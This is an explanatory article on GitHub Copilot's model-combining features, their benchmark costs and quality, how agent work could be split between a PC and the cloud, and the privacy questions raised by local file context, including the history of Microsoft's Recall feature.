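Two models working on one codebase can do damage that a single model can't, for example if the developer cancels the job while a second model is halfway through replacing the first one's work. GitHub designed HydraFusion around five principles that deal mostly with such problems.

Before it starts, HydraFusion checks that the workflow makes sense, that the chosen models are available, and that there is a fallback. GitHub calls this validated routing. Bounded execution gives every step a time limit and a way to cancel it, so a stuck model can't run up costs indefinitely. Under isolated review, critics have no tools, and only the models that solve the task work in the shared project folder, where the usual permission rules apply.

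Fail-safe application means that HydraFusion applies none of the changes if the developer cancels the workflow or the result fails validation. Otherwise the developer gets a single set of changes, however many models contributed. Finally, complete accounting means that the cost of a task includes every draft, review, retry and fallback. Leaving out rejected drafts could make a cascade look cheaper than it is.

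Switching models also makes it more expensive to process a conversation. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge about 90 percent less to read it again. A different model can't use that cache, so it reads the whole conversation at full price. Auto's router therefore normally keeps the same model until the software summarizes the conversation. HydraFusion can't avoid the added expense as easily because its purpose is to combine models. GitHub said it still had to improve caching, and advised developers to start with substantial, well-defined tasks that fit in one prompt. Long sessions with many exchanges were to come later.

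### GitHub's results against Claude Opus 5

GitHub compared HydraFusion with Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the command-line test that Microsoft also used for its local coding model. DeepSWE tasks require repairs across several files of a large codebase. GitHub made CheckpointBench from real GitHub Copilot sessions, each tied to a fixed version of a public project so that the test can be repeated. Quality here is the share of tasks with a confirmed correct result.

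| Benchmark | Quality compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67 percent lower |
| DeepSWE | 1.5 points lower | 36 percent lower |
| CheckpointBench | 0.1 points lower | 65 percent lower |

The savings are smallest on DeepSWE, which GitHub describes as the more demanding test. This fits the cascade formula, because a cheap model's drafts fail more often on hard tasks. With the prices in the earlier example, a cascade would need to accept 91 percent of drafts to save 67 percent, but only 60 percent to save 36 percent. HydraFusion mixes cascades with its other workflows, so its actual acceptance rates may be quite different.

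These numbers are favorable because GitHub reports the best configuration it found after tuning, and it used the same three benchmarks to guide the tuning. When a team tries many configurations and publishes the winner, part of the winner's lead is usually luck. A fair test would use tasks that weren't used to choose the configuration. GitHub says it included DeepSWE partly because Terminal-Bench 2.1 is close to saturated, meaning that good models already solve most of it.

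All the models also ran at medium reasoning, a setting that limits how long a model works on a problem before answering. Many developers who pay for Opus 5 would raise the setting for a hard task. Because HydraFusion gets extra thinking from its second model, it would be natural to compare it with Opus 5 at a higher setting, but the published comparison doesn't include that.

The small differences in quality are probably due to chance. In a separate evaluation of its coding agent, GitHub treated gaps between tools as "effective parity" when random variation in the models' answers could explain them. Garg and colleagues found that even a gap of 3.2 points on 500 tasks was not statistically significant. By that standard, HydraFusion roughly matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE and CheckpointBench, and its lead on Terminal-Bench needs confirmation. The savings are much larger than the differences in quality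 and harder to attribute to chance.

However, savings on benchmarks can shrink in real use. On SWE-Bench Verified, Auto's router cut costs by 54 percent compared with always using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and solved nearly as many tasks. Microsoft then tried the router on close to a million users for two weeks, while a similar number used the older system. The estimated saving was 7 to 20 percent compared with sending all that traffic to the flagship model. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it is a good reason not to expect a company's bill to fall by 67 percent.

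### From HydraFusion to GitHub Copilot Fusion

On 30 September, GitHub extended the preview to VS Code and the GitHub Copilot app. *HydraFusion in VS Code and the GitHub Copilot app* (GitHub, 2026) describes this as the top request from early users. The update also showed more clearly what the system was doing at each step, which helps when a task passes through several models and takes a while. It was available to individual Pro and Pro+ users and to business customers whose administrators allowed preview features.

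On 28 October, at its Universe conference, GitHub released GitHub Copilot Fusion as a finished product on all GitHub Copilot plans. Fusion replaces HydraFusion and Auto, combining HydraFusion's three workflows with Auto's method of selecting a model. GitHub automatically moved people who had chosen Auto, HydraFusion or HydraFusion Max to the matching Fusion setting. Rodriguez told Franzen that Fusion is "an orchestration engine at runtime", not a model.

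Developers can set Fusion to Standard for everyday coding, High for harder problems, or Max for the most demanding work. The setting determines which models Fusion prioritizes, and Fusion picks the workflow for each prompt. Administrators can exclude particular models or make Fusion the default for their staff. In GitHub's announcement, an engineer at the telecoms company AT&T said Fusion was useful because developers there would switch to a powerful model for a complex task and then forget to switch back.

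On 17 November, GitHub expanded Fusion again, adding it to the GitHub website, Visual Studio (Microsoft's larger programming suite) and test versions of the mobile apps (GitHub, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Fusion updates*). It also added another model to each setting, including Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 for Standard.

### Artificial Analysis's tests of Fusion

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. Its Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to repository work, command-line tasks and technical questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) reports that Fusion Max cost an average of $5.59 per task, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost $11.42 with Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting. Fusion Max was 51 percent cheaper and scored 60, two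 points lower than Claude Code. This comparison is tougher than GitHub's in September because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and ran at full effort.

Fusion's results varied considerably by type of work. It led narrowly on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 71 points. On FrontierCode, which tests changes to software projects, it scored 51 against 56 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. It also trailed on questions about code, with 57. It may be a coincidence that Fusion did best on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose predecessor was one of the benchmarks GitHub used to tune HydraFusion. The FrontierCode result is more relevant to a team that works mostly on large existing projects.

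Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. Dividing cost by tokens gives close to 80 cents per million for both, so nearly all of the saving came from processing fewer tokens. This is a little surprising, because replacing an expensive model with a cheap one would be expected to save money mainly by lowering the average price per token. The harness may partly explain the result. Artificial Analysis ran Fusion in GitHub's harness and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's, so the test can't separate the effect of combining models from that of using different software around them.

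Devin Fusion, another product that combines models, pairs Opus 5.5 with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. It scored 62 at $8.00 per task, matching Claude Code's score at 30 percent lower cost. GitHub's system scored two points lower but saved more.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has claimed savings of up to 77 percent. Franzen traces that figure to GitHub's own DeepSWE tests and warns against confusing this maximum with the 51 percent average that Artificial Analysis measured. GitHub also says that Fusion took about 40 percent less time per task than Claude Code, a figure that Artificial Analysis did not include in its article. In November, GitHub reported that Fusion Max had solved 71.2 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points more than Opus 5.5, at 57 percent lower cost.

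Faisal (2026) reports in *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark at a Third of Claude Code's* that Fusion was at the top of the index on 4 December. Its average cost was $4.13 per task, 67 percent less than the $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. GitHub's September test on Terminal-Bench found the same percentage saving, but the two results are otherwise unrelated. Fusion again scored 60, but on version 2.1 of the index, which uses newer editions of the tests, so this score is not comparable with the earlier one.

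The lead is small. In *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix) reports that Google's agent with Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 66 command-line tasks in the index, so solving two more of them would raise an agent's overall score by a point. The difference in cost is far too large to be explained by a few tasks. But it is based on the prices providers charge per token, and many developers pay for a subscription instead.

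In its October article, Artificial Analysis named only models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Fusion's pool, all of which run in the cloud. A local model would write the drafts in a cascade almost for free, but it would be weaker and slower than most of the models in these tests.

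## How is a task divided between the PC and the cloud?

Microsoft has explained in some detail how GitHub Copilot chooses between the PC and the cloud. Software makes the choice based on the task and what each model has already processed, and the developer can override it. For Copilot itself, Microsoft has given only the general rule that light work stays on the PC and heavy work goes to the cloud.

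### The choice in GitHub Copilot

According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Adds Auto AI Model Selection to Visual Studio Code*, when Microsoft first previewed Auto in VS Code, it already planned for Auto to switch between small local models and large cloud models depending on the task. That early version chose models to suit Microsoft, which had to spread millions of requests a day across them. Microsoft intended Auto to become the best choice for most users later.

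In June 2026, Auto still chose among cloud models. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) lists two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI as examples.

The October plan added the PC as a place to run models. According to the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026), developers using GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app or VS Code can let Auto decide whether to use the local model, or select it themselves. In a session with several exchanges, Auto takes into account the context of the task and the state of the cache to avoid discarding useful work. Microsoft has not published how much weight Auto gives each factor.

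Microsoft's tests on a Surface Laptop Ultra show why the cache matters. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash read 64,000-token prompts at 923.5 tokens a second and 128,000-token prompts at 769.8. A local model that took over a session from the cloud would therefore need about 70 seconds to read 64,000 tokens of history, or nearly three minutes for 128,000, before it could start responding. If the same model had handled the session from the start, its cache would already hold the history and it would have to read only what was new. A 2,000-token file would take two or three seconds.

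When a long coding session moves to the PC, sending the text over the network takes far less time than processing it there. The text of 64,000 tokens is roughly a quarter of a megabyte, which a connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits a second can send in 0.2 seconds.

How much work Auto can safely keep on the PC also depends on how good the local model is. 송 reports scores from Microsoft's developer post for the compressed MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. It solved 70.8 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 72.6 percent for the cloud version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 66.3 percent and the cloud version 62.9 percent, but the difference is only three of 89 tasks and is probably luck. On these two tests, the versions are "comparable," as Microsoft describes them.

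Developers who choose for themselves can name a provider, a model or an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests for a model), according to 新浪网's *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构* (2026). They can run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash through Windows ML, Microsoft's software for running models on a PC, or connect any local program that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

A model reached through a local address may still run in the cloud. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a PC, can also forward requests to cloud models. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* used a cloud model this way, through Ollama on a local machine.

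These details describe Auto as Microsoft presented it on 7 October. GitHub replaced Auto with Fusion three weeks later, so some of the controls may have changed.

### The choice in Copilot

Jacob Andreou has given the fullest description of how the general assistant will divide tasks. According to Herrera, he said Copilot will run tasks without the cloud when they don't need heavy compute.

This rule has an important gap because the amount of computing a task needs is a poor measure of its difficulty. Searching 500 pages for one invoice number takes a lot of computing, but a small model can do it. Deciding whether a two-line email changes the terms of a contract takes very little, yet a small model may well get it wrong. A router that used only this measure would wrongly send the first task to the cloud and keep the second on the PC.

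Analysts have not explained how to divide the work either. Signal65's *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a report on Windows as a system for agents, treats "Hybrid Execution" as a separate category and describes it as placing intelligence where it makes the most sense. This states a goal but doesn't give a test that a router could use to decide where a task should run.

The table compares what is known about the two products.

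| Question | GitHub Copilot | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| What decides where a task runs? | Auto considers task context and cache state, with unknown weights | "Heavy compute" goes to the cloud, with no published threshold |
| Can the user overrule the choice? | Yes, by selecting a local model | Microsoft hasn't said |
| Can an administrator? | Auto follows administrators' model settings | Microsoft hasn't said |
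| Can the user see where a task ran? | Partly: the CLI shows which model Auto used | Microsoft hasn't said |
| What happens offline? | The CLI has an offline mode for the user's own models | Microsoft hasn't said |

The entries on administrators and on showing the model come from GitHub's April announcement of Auto for the CLI (GitHub, 2026), when all the models were in the cloud. With local models, a developer who sees the name MAI-Code-1.1-Flash may not know which machine did the work, because that model has both a cloud version and a PC version.

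As 송 points out, selecting a local model is different from working offline, because the program around the model may still contact GitHub. Brethof AI found that Copilot CLI never fell back to GitHub's models when it ran through Ollama, but it sent usage data to GitHub by default, even without a sign-in. Offline mode stops this data from being sent. GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026) says the tool can work in air-gapped environments, which have no outside network connection. In that setup, the user's own model replaces GitHub's routing.

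Automatic routing is harder to offer offline, because a router in the cloud can't receive requests when the connection is down. A router on the PC avoids this problem and can be small enough to fit there. The predictor that Garg and colleagues built for Auto takes up only about 300 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

### Whole requests, single steps and sub-agents

An agent works in a loop. The model processes the conversation and calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Hybrid intelligence changes where the model runs, but the tools that work on local files stay on the PC either way. GitHub (2026) called model execution and tool isolation "separate concerns" when it announced its local sandbox on 7 October. A cloud model can therefore work on files on a laptop, but any text it processes must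 be sent to the cloud.

The simplest division is by whole request, with one model handling everything from the user's message to the finished result. If that model is local, its inference sends nothing over the network. If it is in the cloud, the PC uploads the message, every file the agent reads and every tool result. Each turn of the agent's loop also adds a network round trip of perhaps a tenth of a second, so 50 turns add about five seconds, which hardly matters in a job lasting several minutes. The model also keeps its cache throughout. But the router has to judge the task before any work begins, and requests are often harder than they look.

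Software can instead choose between the PC and the cloud at each step. A cloud model might plan a change to a program, a local model make the edits, and the cloud model review them. This uses the expensive cloud model only for the steps that need it, but every switch causes a delay because the model taking over has to read whatever happened since its last turn. Suppose a local model must write 500 tokens in a session that has reached 64,000 tokens. Writing them takes about 10 seconds at 50 tokens a second, which is in the middle of the range that Sina (新浪网) reports for Microsoft's laptop. If the model has no cache of the session, it must first spend 70 seconds reading it.

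A PC can shorten that wait by keeping the local model and its cache in memory between steps. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash takes up as much as 75.5 GB with its full context, so only PCs with the most memory can do this. 송 notes that keeping the model loaded still doesn't guarantee steady response times.

Handing over a self-contained job avoids most of the rereading. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, the orchestrator, starts for one part of a task. It begins with a short, new context containing its instructions, and returns only its result. GitHub Copilot CLI does this with the /fleet command. According to htekdev's *Every Build, Every Feature*, a list of the tool's releases, the command became available to all users in February 2026, and two days later GitHub had the orchestrator check its sub-agents' work. At Build in June, Microsoft extended the idea to orchestrators and sub-agents on different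 machines. Thurrott had expected agents to come to Windows, but not "hybrid agents with local AI sub-agents".

Using a local sub-agent can greatly reduce network traffic. Suppose an orchestrator in the cloud has to find which of 20 files use an outdated function, and each file has 3,000 tokens. If it reads the files itself, 60,000 tokens cross the network. A local sub-agent might need a few hundred tokens of instructions and send back a 500-token list. A Surface Laptop Ultra would take about a minute to read the files, though the orchestrator could do other work in the meantime. Starting 10 local sub-agents wouldn't make the job 10 times faster, since they would all share one chip.

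The orchestrator can't easily check a sub-agent's result. If it receives only a list of seven files, it can't detect that the sub-agent missed an eighth. It could read all 20 files itself, but then all 60,000 tokens would cross the network after all. Code can often be checked with less data, because the PC can run the program's tests and report in a few words whether they passed. There is no such test for summarizing letters or sorting photos.

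The orchestrator, the model that delegates work to the others, can run in the cloud or on the PC. With a cloud orchestrator, a capable model decides what to delegate, but every task needs a connection. Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan can direct other agents from the PC, which would allow a local model to lead and send tasks to the cloud when it needs help. This better fits Microsoft's promise that Copilot will use the cloud only when it must. But the local model then has to detect when a task is beyond its ability, and it may fail to do so if it misinterprets the task.

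### Andreou's tax files, step by step

Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot would gather the tax files in Andreou's example without the cloud, so the table is a plausible reconstruction of the job.

| Step | What could do it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Small local model | It assumes the wrong tax year |
| List the documents needed | Stronger model, or last year's tax folder as a guide | Rules differ by country and change from year to year |
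| Search the laptop | Ordinary search software | A payslip has a name like "scan0041" |
| Read and label each file | Small local model, with text recognition for scans | It misreads a date or sender |
| Choose between duplicates and corrected forms | Possibly a stronger model | It keeps the outdated version |
| Notice what is missing | Stronger model | A bank never sent its statement |
| Copy the files into one folder | Ordinary software, with the user's permission | Two files have the same name |

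Most of the work is reading and labeling, which small models do best because each decision concerns one short document and has a limited set of answers. Forty candidate files of 1,500 tokens each would total 60,000 tokens, nearly twice the context of Aion 1.0 Plan, so the model would have to read them in batches or one at a time and keep notes.

The two steps that most need a stronger model involve very little text. To draw up the list of documents, Copilot could ask a cloud model what a self-employed person with a rented-out flat has to submit, without sending any files. To find gaps, it could send the model a list of the documents it found. Either request would break the promise of doing the job without the cloud, and even a list of documents reveals something about a person's finances. Copilot could avoid the cloud by comparing this year's files with last year's, but that would miss anything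 new, such as a first payment from a pension fund.

Some mistakes in this job are also easier to spot than others. If the model labels 98 percent of the 40 files correctly, it gets about one wrong on average. A holiday receipt in the tax folder is easy to see and delete, but nothing in the folder shows that a statement of investment income is missing, so the user may find out only when the tax office writes. A sensible design would include doubtful files and mark them for the user to check.

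Andreou also said that avoiding the cloud makes the job faster. That depends on what Copilot would otherwise have to upload. The text of those 40 files would upload in a fraction of a second, so staying local would save almost no network time. If the files were 1 MB scans that needed a cloud model to read, uploading them at 10 megabits a second would take 32 seconds. But without the cloud, the laptop has to do all the reading itself, and an ordinary Copilot+ PC is much less powerful than the machine in Microsoft's tests.

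### Experiments with divided work

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2025) tested a division of work much like the one between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. A small model on the user's device had access to long financial, medical and scientific documents, and a frontier model in the cloud had to answer questions about them without reading them in full. The researchers compared two ways for the models to cooperate, measuring how much each cut cloud costs and how close its accuracy came to that of the cloud model alone.

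In the simpler version, the cloud model sent questions in a chat to the local model, which looked for the answers in the document. This cut cloud costs by a factor of 30.4 but kept only 87 percent of the cloud model's performance. The local model performed poorly on instructions with several parts and on reasoning over long texts.

The second version, called MinionS, gave the local model easier work. The cloud model split the question into small jobs, each covering a short piece of the document, and the local model did them in parallel. The cloud model then combined the results and could request another round if something was missing. MinionS kept 97.9 percent of the cloud model's performance and cut costs by a factor of 5.7. If the cloud model alone answered 75 of 100 questions correctly, MinionS would answer about 73 correctly and the chat version about 65.

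The better protocol cost over five times as much in cloud charges as the simple chat because more text passed between the models. Both were still far cheaper than using the cloud alone. The more useful finding for Copilot is that the same kind of small model did much better when given one narrow question about one short passage. Labeling tax documents one at a time fits that pattern well.

*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) describes a router trained to predict how hard a request is and send the whole request to a small or a large model accordingly. The router cut calls to the large model by up to 40 percent with no drop in answer quality. The operator could also change the balance between cost and quality while the system was running.

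*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) examines how much work such a router could at best keep on the device. The study tested more than 20 local models on a million real chat and reasoning questions. The models could accurately answer 88.7 percent of the questions if each question went to the local model that handled it best. With a single model, the share was 71.3 percent in 2025, up from 23.2 percent two years earlier.

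The rapid improvement supports Microsoft's bet that local models will be able to take on more work. But 88.7 percent is a ceiling, since a real router doesn't know in advance which model will succeed. All the questions were also single-turn, meaning the model answered once and the exchange ended.

### Why long tasks are different

GPT OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, was among the local models tested on single questions in *Intelligence per Watt*. 송 reports that in Microsoft's October comparison, a compressed version of it solved 32 percent of the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and 23.6 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A model can be good enough for most everyday questions and still fail at about three quarters of command-line tasks like these, so a router trained on chat would send it far too much agent work.

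MAI-Code-1.1-Flash did two to three times as well on the same tests, so local hardware itself is not the limit. Its developers optimized it for coding, but Copilot's planned work on files and settings is more varied, so strong coding scores are only weak evidence that a local model will do that work well.

A local model's mistakes also have different consequences in MinionS than in an agent. In MinionS, a wrong answer about one passage is one input among many, and the cloud model can ignore it or ask again. An agent acts on its mistakes, so if a local model renames the wrong folder at step 3, every later step starts from the wrong folder. A stronger model that takes over at step 10 may treat the new name as correct.

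*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models became less accurate per step as a long task went on, even when they were given the plan and all the necessary knowledge and only had to carry it out. One cause was that models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the conversation. This happened to larger models too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A cloud model that inherits a conversation full of a local model's errors could be affected in a similar way, though the experiment did not involve handing work from one model to another.

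Checking a local model's work can make up for its lower accuracy, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a cloud model gets 99.5 percent of steps right, a local model gets 98 percent right, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. The cloud model alone completes a 50-step task 78 percent of the time. If the local model does the first 10 steps, the success rate falls to 67 percent. It returns to 78 percent if a check after step 10 catches four out of five failures and the cloud model then redoes the first 10 steps. The cloud model still does only 40 of the 50 steps in most runs.

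The timing of the check also matters. If nobody notices an error from step 3 until step 50, the cloud model has done 40 steps of expensive work for nothing. Microsoft's comparison on benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified doesn't measure this waste, because each model worked alone from start to finish. To evaluate hybrid intelligence, Microsoft would have to run long tasks that switch between the PC and the cloud partway through, and count how often errors made on one side go uncorrected on the other.

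## What can Copilot read on the PC, and where does the data go?

Microsoft plans to let Copilot read files, diagnostic information and recent activity on a Copilot+ PC, with the user's permission. If a local model does all the work, none of this has to leave the machine. When a cloud model takes part, the passages it needs go to the cloud with the request. Microsoft's rules for keeping and using that text differ between personal and work accounts.

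### Files, diagnostics and "recent activity"

*Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of file access in which Copilot can refer to a report the user is drafting, without the user pasting any of it into the chat. This is convenient, but someone who pastes text knows exactly what Copilot received, whereas with local context, software picks the passages and may include some that the user would have left out.

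Diagnostic information is data about the PC itself, such as error logs, driver versions and network settings. In November, Microsoft showed a video of Copilot troubleshooting a Windows 11 PC. Allan (2026), in *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*, calls the clip a first glimpse of these local diagnostics, which only Copilot+ PCs will get. Diagnostic data can be personal, because an error log can contain user names and document names.

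"Recent activity" is the vaguest of the three. Millward lists it alongside files, and Nová (2026), in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*, says it will give Copilot more context for its answers, but neither defines it. Several records on a Windows PC would fit the phrase, including Recall, a searchable history of screenshots.

| Possible source | What it holds | What it could reveal |
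|---|---|---|
| List of recently opened files | Names, locations and times | Which documents a person works on, but not their contents |
| Recall | Regular pictures of the screen and the text in them | Web pages, messages and most other things the person looked at |
| Project Pantheon, an app in testing | Items the user chose to save | Only what the user put there |
| Windows event logs | Crashes, updates, sign-ins and device errors | When the PC was in use and what failed |

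The list of recently opened files is the most likely source. A test version of Copilot already used it in August 2025, showing items from the Windows "Recent" folder on its home page. Microsoft said at the time that Copilot did not scan the whole PC and uploaded a file only when the user attached it. The list also needs no setup, whereas Recall works only for people who have switched it on.

Using Recall would be awkward for Microsoft because it had already promised business partners, in a post titled *Copilot+ PCs enhance AI with new features for improved productivity and creativity*, that Recall data "is not sent to the cloud" (Linton, 2025). Copilot would break that promise if it copied a sentence from a snapshot into a cloud model's input, but it could still use a local model to search the snapshots.

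### How far permission might reach

A permission could cover one file, one folder, one conversation or the whole PC. Andreou's tax example only works with a broad permission, because the user would have to let Copilot search widely before knowing what it would find.

Microsoft's earlier experiments with agents suggest what the choice might look like. In late 2025 it tested a Windows setting that gave agents access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. Users could choose to always allow an agent, have it ask every time, or refuse it access. But the choice applied to all six folders together, so users couldn't share Pictures without also sharing Documents. If Copilot adopts the same design, one click could give it access to most of the files many people have saved.

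Withdrawing permission would stop Copilot from reading more, but it would not delete earlier answers in the chat history that quote a file, or any copies that a cloud service had kept. The user would have to delete those separately.

On a work PC, what Copilot can read also depends on the employer's file permissions. Chen reports that Copilot in Microsoft 365 often has the full access rights of the person signed in. If someone in payroll accidentally shares a salary list with the whole company, every employee can open it, but few will know it exists. An assistant that searches everything an employee can open may show them the list even if they weren't looking for it. Administrators can narrow an agent's access by setting up MXC policies.

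### How software finds the right passage

A model can't read every file on the PC each time someone asks a question. Even at the best speed Microsoft measured on the Surface Laptop Ultra, reading 20,000 documents of 1,500 tokens each would take nine hours.

Search software therefore builds an index in advance. A keyword index, like the one at the back of a book, lists where each word appears, in this case by file. To find "boiler warranty", the software takes the lists for the two words and returns the files on both. This is very fast, but it misses a letter about "the guarantee for your heating system". Millward reports that Microsoft is improving how the new Windows Search handles synonyms and typing errors, which would help with some of these cases.

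A semantic index goes further by matching meanings. Microsoft's *New experiences coming to Copilot+ PCs and Windows 11* (2024) describes a search for "BBQ party" that finds files without the user having to remember their names. Systems of this kind usually work as follows. The software divides each document into passages of, say, 300 tokens. A small neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores these vectors. When the user searches, the same model turns the query into a vector, and the software looks for the closest matches:

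similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A simplified example uses vectors of three numbers, each vector with a length of 1. If the query "BBQ party" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a note about grilling sausages becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. An invoice for garden furniture at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36, so the note ranks first even though it shares no words with the query.

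Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but a laptop can still search them quickly. The 20,000 documents above would make 100,000 passages. With 384 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, the index would take up about 154 MB. Comparing a query with every passage would take about 38 million multiplications, which a modern processor finishes in a fraction of a second. So the PC can find the relevant passages itself, even if Copilot needs the cloud to answer the question.

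The software then copies the best passages into the model's input, next to the user's question and some instructions. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. For example, five 300-token passages plus 500 tokens for the question and instructions total 2,000 tokens, a small part of the 32,000 that Aion 1.0 Plan can handle. The model answers from these passages, so it may give a wrong answer that sounds well supported if the search found the wrong ones.

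The copying step also distinguishes local context from Copilot's older file search, which could show someone where a contract was without reading it. Microsoft says the older search relied on existing Windows functions. Copilot may well use the same functions to find files for local context, but it would then copy their contents into the model's input.

An index needs as much protection as the files it covers, because a thief who copied only the index could learn a good deal about their contents. A keyword index contains the files' words, and vectors can reveal the text they represent. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a system to reconstruct text from its vectors, and it recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly.

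### What a cloud request takes with it

Nová reports that Microsoft wants to give users more control over their data. This claim is sound for a task that stays on the PC, because the index, the passages and the model are all on the machine and no server needs to receive them.

The chat history is a possible exception. Many assistants save conversations to the user's account so that they appear on other devices. If Copilot saved a local model's answer this way, and the answer quoted a bank statement, the quotation would leave the PC even though no cloud model had processed it.

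When a cloud model answers, it receives the 2,000 tokens in the earlier example, about 8 KB of text and a tiny share of what the index covers. But that text may include private details unrelated to the question, because software usually divides documents by length or layout. A question about when a lease ends might retrieve a 225-word passage that also gives the rent, the landlord's bank account and the names of the other tenants.

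An agent sends more data. If it reads 1,000 tokens of files at each of 30 steps, it uploads 30,000 tokens, or about 22,500 words. The user sees only the finished result, so they may get a short answer and not realize how much was uploaded.

The rule for choosing the cloud makes this worse, because Andreou bases it on how much computing a task needs, regardless of how private the task is. A hard question about a medical report would go to the cloud while an easy one about a recipe would stay on the PC, which is the opposite of what someone who cares about privacy would want. The simplest remedy would be a switch that keeps chosen folders away from cloud models, even if Copilot then gives worse answers about them.

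A local model could also remove private details before it asks the cloud for help. In *PAPILLON* (2024), Li Siyan and colleagues tested this on real chatbot requests that contained personal information. Their best system kept answer quality high for 85.5 percent of requests and leaked 7.5 percent of the private details. However, this approach works best when the private details don't affect the answer, as with an applicant's name in a covering letter. A cloud model can't explain a rare diagnosis if the local model has removed it from the request.

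Windows can back up the Desktop, Documents and Pictures folders to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and many people leave this on. The contents of those files are then already on Microsoft's servers, even if Copilot processes them with a local model. Using a local model only avoids creating a second copy in Copilot's systems, where different rules apply.

### Retention, training and advertising

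In late 2025, Microsoft's general terms for Copilot treated personal and work accounts very differently. Those terms predate the redesigned Copilot and local context, so Microsoft may have changed some of them since.

| Question | Personal account | Work account with Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| How long does Microsoft keep chats? | 18 months by default, or until the user deletes them | As long as the employer's retention policy requires |
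| Do they train AI models? | Chats can, in many countries, unless the user opts out; uploaded files do not | Prompts, answers and company data do not train the underlying models |
| Can they affect advertising? | Microsoft promises not to target ads using email, documents, photos or other personal files | The contract bars Microsoft from using customer data for advertising |

The terms for personal accounts let Microsoft train on chats but not on uploaded files. It's unclear which rule applies to local context, such as a passage that Copilot finds by itself. The user never uploaded the passage, but it becomes part of the chat once the model repeats it in an answer. Opting out of training would remove most of this uncertainty, but the 18-month storage period would still apply.

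The advertising promise has a similar gap. Besides personal files, it covers email and "human-to-human chat", and a conversation with Copilot is neither. If someone asks Copilot to compare three loan offers saved on the PC, the promise covers the offers but doesn't clearly cover the fact that this person is looking for a loan.

Work accounts protect users' data from Microsoft better than personal accounts do, but they don't protect it from the employer. A company can keep and search its employees' prompts and Copilot's answers, for example in a legal dispute. An employee who asks Copilot about a hospital letter on a work laptop may therefore create a record that the company can read. If someone uses a personal Copilot account on a PC with company files, passages from those files could fall under the weaker consumer terms.

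### Recall as a precedent

Microsoft has already tried once, with Recall, to persuade people that AI could safely remember what they do on a PC. It announced the feature on 20 May 2024 as a main attraction of the first Copilot+ PCs. Recall saved a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and let the user search it in ordinary language. Microsoft planned to switch it on by default and stressed that the data never left the device.

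Security researchers soon showed that this guaranteed little. Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database in the user's folder. Disk encryption protected a laptop that was switched off, but while the owner was signed in, malware running under the same account could read the whole database. Alexander Hagenah published a free tool, TotalRecall, that copied and searched it. Criminals already used infostealers, programs that collect passwords and files from infected PCs. Recall would have given them a long record of a person's activity in one place.

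Microsoft gave way within three weeks, promising on 7 June to make Recall opt-in, encrypt the database and require Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June it dropped Recall from the launch of the new PCs planned for 18 June. David Weston, then in charge of operating system security, described the redesign that September. Recall now decrypts snapshots only inside an enclave, a region of memory that other programs can't read, even with administrator rights. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users can remove Recall altogether.

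Microsoft released the new version to volunteers in the Insider program in November 2024 and more widely in April 2025, ten months late and still labeled a preview. Linton's post from that April lists the main protections as opt-in, Windows Hello, encryption and isolation. These substantial improvements directly address Beaumont's original finding.

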